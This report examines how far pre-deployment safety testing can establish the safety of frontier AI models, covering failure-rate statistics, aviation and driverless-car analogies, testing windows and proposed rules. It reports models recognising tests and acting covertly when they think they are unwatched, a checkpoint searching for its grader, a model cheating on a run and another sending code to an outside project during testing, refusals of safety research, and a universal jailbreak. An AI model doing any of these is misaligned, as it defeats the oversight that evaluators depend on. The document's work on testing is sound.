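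Automation has been less successful at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that models had to devise new evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is one organisation's experience, and models are improving quickly, so the result may not hold for long. But for now, people still have to design the new tests that Charnock and colleagues say short windows leave no time for.

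Faster reading would not shorten the eight-week biology trial either, or help METR decide how to score a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. Testers would benefit from the days they saved only if the developer did not shorten their testing window in response.

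## How much a given amount of testing can show

Testers have to infer from a limited number of trials how a model will behave in a much larger number of real uses. This is true even if they have the final checkpoint, a cooperative developer, and enough computers and staff to run and read as many tests as they like. The limits of that inference are the same for software, cars and language models.

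### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails, in some defined way, in a fraction *p* of its uses. If the trials are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention, they look for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

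Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit and the shortcut the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to a team that runs 200,000 trials a day without a failure, on a model that people will use 100 million times a day.

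| Testing period | Trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures that the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 20 days | 4 million | 0.75 in a million | 75 |
| 100 days | 20 million | 0.15 in a million | 15 |
| 1,500 days | 300 million | 0.01 in a million | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero. How much the limit matters depends on the kind of failure. In 100 million uses, 75 wrong answers about geography would hardly matter, but 75 sets of working instructions for a chemical weapon would. If the team saw one failure in its 20 days, the limit would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2 in a million.

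Adding computers has the same effect here as adding days. A team that could run 800,000 trials a day would reach the 20-day limit on the failure rate in five days. Long tasks are different because testers can run far fewer of them. In the earlier four-week example, 900 runs without a failure would support a limit of only 1 in 300. Even that limit is generous, because the runs were six attempts at each of 150 tasks. The sample for estimating the share of new tasks on which the model would fail is therefore 150, which gives a limit of 1 in 50.

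### Aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

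Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. The calculation assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure, that the test conditions match real operation, and that the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

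Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead project the improvement that comes from fixing bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that software has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without failing if it has already run for *t* hours without failing. This assumes a constant failure rate, realistic tests and no other information about the software. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. The chance is at least 95% only for about the next 53 hours.

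Engineers can justify more confidence if they have other good evidence, such as a record of similar products, but the record has to be long. Under similar assumptions, if *n* earlier products all met the requirement, the chance that the next one does is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's first ten models were all safe, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of being safe, provided that it resembled the earlier ones, which a much more capable model may not.

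Repairs also weaken the evidence, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and so can a late change to an AI model. If a developer replaces the checkpoint after 19 days without a failure, only the final day's 200,000 trials test the version that customers will get, and they support an upper limit on its failure rate of 15 in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged that their basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the test equipment was sound and recognised every failure. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford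 more than ten copies of an aircraft system, whereas an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did cause deaths and the developer wanted to measure the rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

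Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before their release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until very many of them were on the roads.

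The driverless taxi company Waymo has since collected much of that evidence by carrying passengers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58, so Waymo's cars had 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Human drivers in those areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a test fleet would have needed to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash just to show that it was no worse.

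Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company reports that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The 275 million figure is based on no deaths occurring and on the national death rate for all roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

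The record also combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't show how safe the latest one is. For each new version, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. The company has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Testers learn more from each trial when they start from rare situations, but such trials don't show how often those situations arise.

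Waymo could gather evidence gradually because it expanded from city to city, and one crash harms only a few people. An AI company can release a model to all its customers on the same day.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 99 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

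Testers can estimate the probability that the model will respond to each test question in the unwanted way, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking the question many times. They then rank the questions by this probability and measure how quickly it rises among the ten highest-ranked questions. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor.

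Suppose that in a set of 1,000 questions, the worst has a 1 in 55 chance of producing a dangerous answer and the tenth-worst has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −4 and −8.

| Number of questions | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2 | 14% |
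| 100,000 (forecast) | −1 | 37% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no failure. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 questions is likely to include one that gets a dangerous answer more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that used the average question as well as the worst ones was too low in 72%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, although such answers may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

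Small risks can also add up. If a million users each ask a question with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the questions the model will get in use, and that the ten worst already show how more extreme ones behave. Jones and colleagues checked it on sets at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 questions to a billion would mean extending the line to a set a million times larger than the test. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers.

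### Where real use differs from the test

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of those. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail on 100 such requests daily, yet the testers could repeat their own trials for years without seeing one of these failures. The AI Security Institute said that its automated tests do not mirror real-world use and cannot support strong claims on their own.

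These limits also assume that every failure is detected. If an automated grader misses half of them, a test with no observed failures supports a limit of 6/*n*. If it misses nine in ten, the limit is 30/*n*, and the 20-day limit rises from 0.75 to 7.5 in a million.

Attackers make the average failure rate much less informative. Ordinary users usually move on after a refusal, but attackers reword the request and try again, and other people can copy any wording that works. Ordinary users would rarely encounter a weakness that affects one prompt in ten million, but it could work almost every time for anyone who knew the prompt.

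Testers can search for weaknesses in the same way, for instance by using software to optimise prompts. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of attack.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The statistics above assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but a model with this ability might not.

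*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. A model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Anthropic has since released more capable models than Opus 4.6, and if the trend has continued, they will be better at this too.

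These scores measure what a model can do when asked, but not how often it reasons about being tested or whether it then behaves differently. To study that, researchers have mostly read models' chains of thought. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, compared an early and a late checkpoint from one OpenAI training run. The share of cases in which the model reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

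The most direct evidence of a change in behaviour comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3, described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, meaning that it hid what it was doing. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning into other cases lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model therefore behaved better when it thought about being tested, although it still misbehaved fairly often.

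Knecht and colleagues got a different result in 2026 with reasoning models whose weights are public. Inserting or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on those models' answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The size of the effect may therefore depend on the model and the behaviour being measured. Testers cannot assume that the o3 result applies to every model, or that a new model is free of the problem.

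A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unwritten awareness in the internal activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside testers would need deep access to a model's internals to repeat either experiment.

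Removing o3's reasoning about being tested made its covert actions about 1.8 times as common. Testers generally don't know this factor for a new model, so they can't adjust their results by it. For a model that misbehaved only when it judged a situation to be real, four million clean trials would be no evidence of good behaviour outside the test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

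Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but this takes time. Hobbhahn said that building a good test now includes a phase of convincing the model that it is not being tested. Sometimes a model doubts even true details. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, would not accept that a successor with a name like o5 could exist, so the team had to change the whole scenario. Hobbhahn also worried that any remedy might make models' awareness of being tested harder to detect without making it less common.

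### What extra time can fix

A longer testing window helps with some of these problems much more than others.

| Problem | Effect of more time | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Lowers the limit in proportion | More computers, or forecasts from near misses |
| Kinds of use missing from the test | Helps if testers write new tests | Examples of real use |
| Failures that the grader misses | Helps if people check more transcripts | A better grader |
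| Attackers who search for weaknesses | Testers find more weaknesses but cannot rule out the rest | Access to the model's internals |
| A model that recognises the test | Helps if testers build more realistic scenarios | Access to the model's internals |
| A late change to the model | Allows new trials but does not restore the old ones | A final version before testing starts |

Longer testing automatically reduces only the first problem. Extending testing from five days to 20 lowers the statistical limit to a quarter of its five-day value, but if the testers spend the extra 15 days repeating the same trials, they learn nothing about unfamiliar uses or a model that recognises the test. They would learn more by testing new scenarios, even though they would run fewer trials.

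### Whether tests can certify a model

These problems help explain why the AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that evaluations were not ready to certify a model as safe. *EvalDetectBench*, a September 2026 paper co-written by two of the institute's researchers, Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, warned that evaluation results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests. The paper is not a statement of the institute's policy, but it shows that a basic obstacle to certification remained two years later.

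Tests can support a certificate when the requirement is narrow and failures are fairly common. The maker of the CV tool in the earlier example wanted it to wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants, and the rates for men and women to differ by no more than two percentage points. If the tool wrongly rejected 3% of men and 4% of women in the test, a random sample of about 1,800 qualified men and 1,800 qualified women would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it met both limits. The software could process the applications in an afternoon, although finding a representative sample might take much longer.

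A certifier could make an equally firm claim about a frontier model if the claim were equally narrow. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure would show that a particular checkpoint refuses at least 99.9% of dangerous requests of a specified kind, if it behaves the same way outside the test. The certificate would not cover other kinds of request, later versions of the model, or people who keep rewording a request until one version works.

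## How long outside testers have had

For recent frontier models, most of the testing windows disclosed in evaluators' reports and developers' system cards lasted between three working days and three weeks. The longest seems to be for GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

### The windows on record

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected quotations about testing time from these documents. miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the originals. The entries below that rest only on this list are therefore less certain than the others. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 mainly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,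 is the American government's counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | miclchen |
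| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | First access on 10 July, four weeks before release; three weeks of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
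| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

GPT-5 is the only entry that reaches the EU code's usual minimum of 20 working days. METR first got access on 10 July, exactly 20 working days before the release, and shared its preliminary results on 1 August.

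For models released since June 2026, the outside testers are easier to identify than the length of their tests. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June and its Claude Fable 5.1 around the start of September. METR also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, as a partnership with Anthropic. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the versions and documents that OpenAI provided but not the number of days METR had for testing.

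It has also become harder to say when a testing period ends. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks. METR published its report on the first day of that preview. Testers could in principle keep working during such a preview, and the company could still act on what they found.

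The AI Security Institute had no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5. During one of those tests, the model submitted code to an outside software project, where a human rejected the code. Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. The pause may explain why the institute did not get the next model, but eWeek leaves the reason open.

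### What the figures leave out

miclchen included only tests with a stated or approximate length, and warns that many models had outside testers but no published duration. The missing windows could be shorter or longer. A company has a reason to publicise a generous window, while an evaluator has a reason to mention a short one, because it limits what the results can show.

The table also leaves out broad red-teaming campaigns, in which a company invites many outside experts to look for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, and continued testing until late June. Google DeepMind gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". These periods are longer than most in the table, but the published accounts do not show how long each expert worked.

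An access period can include time not spent testing. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red-teaming, and the rest may have gone to preparation and other work. The two figures for o3 may differ for a similar reason, since one might include analysis or writing. The figures also don't include the number of testers. Ten testers with their tests ready can do more in a week than two can in three weeks.

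Some testers had a version that customers never used. The AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot did, and somewhat more often mentioned being evaluated. It saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected the institute's main finding to hold. For Opus 4.6, the institute itself later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to fit the final model.

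Developers' own testing lasts longer than these windows. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, including versions without safeguards, and used the highest score from any of them in its assessment of dangerous abilities. Its automated audit of the model's behaviour included about 2,400 simulated investigations. Anthropic also drew on trial use by its own staff and by outside users who had agreed to let it study their data. So a model that an outside tester had for three days had gone through far more testing than that. But the company that did most of that testing also decided whether to release the model.

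### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight working days for testing. miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its testing window was shorter than the gap between the dates.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning behaviour that seriously conflicts with the developer's intentions. But the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo warned that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment"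 of the model.

In three working days, the AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no case in which it did. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, and refused to help with safety research in 26%, down from 60%.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference between the two testers. The institute had tested Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage in November, using software it had built to make the scenarios resemble real programming. It could reuse that work in February, while Apollo judged that it needed new experiments.

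The institute tried only a few sabotage scenarios, and its tests could have missed a model that sabotaged research extremely rarely or only when it predicted that nobody would catch it. When asked about a single interaction from an evaluation, Opus 4.6 correctly identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The low rate at which Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested was therefore weak evidence that it had not recognised the tests.

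Anthropic investigated the same problem in the experiment described earlier, which suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic concluded that this awareness might modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests, and that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than it had in the tests. If Anthropic is right, the problem that stopped Apollo did not hide a serious danger. But customers had to rely on the developer for that conclusion when the model came out.

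A few more days might not have been enough for Apollo. The joint summary does not estimate how long the new experiments would have taken or say whether Apollo asked for an extension. Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in working with Apollo and others on evaluation awareness.

Some of the assessment continued after the release. On 10 February, five days after the launch, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR had access to an unredacted version and published its review of the report on 12 March, when customers had been using the model for five weeks (METR, 2026).

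Anthropic's staff were short of time as well. According to the system card, they used Opus 4.6 extensively "under time pressure" to fix the software testing it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could use such work to distort its own evaluation. Anthropic thought this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence of such aims. It warned that, as models improve and schedules remain tight, staff may accept changes to test software without fully understanding them.

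### What testers told the press

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who described short deadlines for OpenAI's staff and other groups that assessed its models, and said that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought that the company should be growing more cautious.

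When Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Each of the newspaper's sources may likewise have seen only part of the testing.

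City AM contrasts the recent deadlines with six months for GPT-4. That comparison probably exaggerates the decline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but the published account does not show that any one tester had the model for that whole time. The story also appeared only days before the release of o3, which METR had at least 15 days to test. Other testers could have had much less.

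Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints in July 2026. Some unnamed testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They did not identify the companies or models, and the article includes no developer's reply about testing windows. Its main named source on the causes is Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. These accounts add to the evidence that some windows are short, but they don't show how long a typical one is.

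### Whether the windows have shrunk

The testing windows in the table lengthen and then shorten, rather than declining steadily. METR's windows for OpenAI models grew from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The AI Security Institute's windows for Anthropic models went from less than a week to eight days, then to three working days. The Institute later tested Mythos 5 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Each series is so short that one unusual model could change its direction.

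In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted some improvement in recent evaluations, including longer periods of access, but found that outside evaluators generally had days rather than weeks. Both observations fit the table, where GPT-5 is an exception to the short access periods.

A shorter window can be reasonable when a model has changed little. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, incremental improvement on models it had already examined, so METR could rely on much of its earlier reasoning about GPT-5. The three days for Opus 4.6 are harder to justify in this way. Anthropic reported that the model scored too high on all of the company's current cybersecurity tests for them to track further progress. It also found it increasingly hard to show that a model remained below the next danger threshold in biology.

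Even if the testing window had stayed the same length, it would have become less adequate, because testers now need to run much longer tasks. A seven-day window fits at most four 40-hour runs, one after another.

### Why the windows are short

Summaries of the Financial Times report mainly attribute the short testing time to competition. City AM says OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. METR's reports on GPT-4.5 and o3, dated to coincide with the releases, appeared 48 days apart. A four-week testing window for the final version of o3 would have taken up more than half of that period. With releases this close together, a company that waits when its competitors do not may lose customers to a less-tested model.

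Developers also finish their models late. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and human trials for Opus 4.5 on an earlier snapshot, because these tests took longer than its automated ones. It then compared scores on the automated tests to check that the released model was no more capable than the snapshot. Outside testers who want to test the final version have to do so between the developer's last change and the release.

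A late repair can use up that time, as happened with GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak. But Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

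Testers can do less in a short window when they share access to the model. Axios reports that researchers often get a single connection, with a cap on its use, and have to share it with other testers. The four-week example earlier assumed that a team could run 50 tasks at once and finish its 900 runs in 7.5 days. If five teams shared that capacity equally, each could run only ten tasks at once, and the same work would take 37.5 days.

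Some delays come from building the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with ten such flaws could cost up to $1 million before anyone had run a model on it. If evaluators cannot afford to build such tests in advance, they start the testing period without them.

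Developers also need people to support outside testers. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up secure access, or may have already assigned those staff to other work. The two sides also have to negotiate terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on common standards and appointing one person at the company to coordinate each evaluation. These steps would save some time without delaying the release.

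Chan attributes most of these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. Testers depend on companies for access to unreleased models, so, in Chan's words, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan sees short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks as consequences of this dependence. This is plausible for the first two, since a company controls both. It is less plausible for the price of software flaws, which would be high even if the law guaranteed access.

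METR views voluntary testing more favourably. It called its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation an excellent step forward and supported trying new arrangements without the extra friction of formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free access and computing credits. Informal cooperation has let METR try methods that no regulator had yet specified, and OpenAI has shared information about internal incidents that it could have kept private.

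A voluntary tester cannot make a company delay a release. Apollo could withhold its assessment of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could still release the model without one.

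## Rules that would fix a minimum testing period

A law could require a company to give its testers a minimum period to work before it releases an AI system. Whoever writes such a rule has to make four decisions about that period.

- What starts the clock. This could be the first checkpoint that testers receive, the final one, or any version close enough to the final one. An early start lets testing overlap with development, but the developer may then change the model while the clock runs.
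- What the clock blocks. A rule can hold back the public release, the company's own use of the model, or the training of the next model. If it covers only the release, employees can use a barely tested model in the meantime.
- What ends the wait. This could be a number of days, or an event such as the completion of an agreed list of tests.
- What happens if the assessor has not finished. The company may be free to go ahead, it may have to keep waiting, or the assessor may get an extension.

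A minimum number of days prevents the company from cutting the tester's work short, and a maximum keeps the assessor from delaying the company indefinitely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has included a minimum testing period since July 2025. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, contains a maximum instead. Two further proposals were published in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a personal post (annawang, 2026), proposed a fixed wait before a company may use a new model internally.

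| Rule | Status | Length | Starts when | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | The evaluation begins | Nothing directly, but a report is due before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | The company gives the government access | Release to trusted partners |
| Amodei's proposal | Proposed law | 60 to 90 days | The company has trained a new frontier model | Its use in research on future models |
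| Anthropic's own wait | Voluntary | 14 days | The company has trained a model that advances the frontier | Its use in research on future models |
| annawang's proposal | Proposed law | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | The company registers the checkpoint with an auditor | All internal use except safety testing |

All five are measured in days. Anthropic has also imposed two delays on itself that depend on a condition. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A condition fits the purpose better than a date, but in both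 cases Anthropic decides whether it has met the condition.

### Twenty business days in the EU code

The code, as quoted by miclchen, calls at least 20 business days appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives the same figure but describes it as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". An evaluator who follows AEF-1 could therefore accept less time for a minor update.

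The 20-day figure is not a mandatory waiting period before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company that has signed the code must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release, which covers its risk analysis and external evaluations, among other things. A company whose testers had only ten days could still submit the report and argue that its model fell outside the "most" cases. The EU's AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

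Outside testers have usually had less than 20 business days, but companies may still have complied with the code, because their own evaluation teams may have had the models for much longer.

### State laws that require a report

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum number of days for testing. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report before it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* explains. The report covers the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. The RAISE Act has the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027.

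A developer that gave outside testers three days, or used none, could comply by disclosing that. These laws still let the public compare companies, and a company might give testers more time to avoid an embarrassing comparison. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on recurring reports and would not require developers to delay a release.

### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

The American order applies to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It describes a voluntary process with several steps.

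1. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of these abilities and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, which may include operators of critical infrastructure. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

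A company that offered the government five days would still comply with the order. If the government had not finished by day 30, the company could go ahead, because the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. The benchmark also does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

In May, the draft order contained a longer review of 90 days, according to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. The White House postponed the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, and Trump signed the shorter version nearly two weeks later. Industry sources told CNN that many AI companies preferred a shorter review because models were developing quickly. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that Trump withdrew the earlier version amid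 concerns about American competitiveness. Neither account gives a technical reason why testers would need 30 days instead of 90.

AI Futures Notes reports that the government has also used stronger powers, delaying Anthropic's Claude Fable through export controls and restricting the public release of GPT-5.6. A company may therefore volunteer for a 30-day review partly to avoid such measures.

#### The classified benchmark and the missing framework

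Secrecy stops developers from training a model on the test questions and attackers from learning from them. But it also stops outside researchers from checking whether the questions measure the right abilities or whether the threshold is sensible. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much a company learns about its own result.

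The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework, and it remains unpublished. The public therefore does not know what kind of access the government gets, who carries out the tests or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

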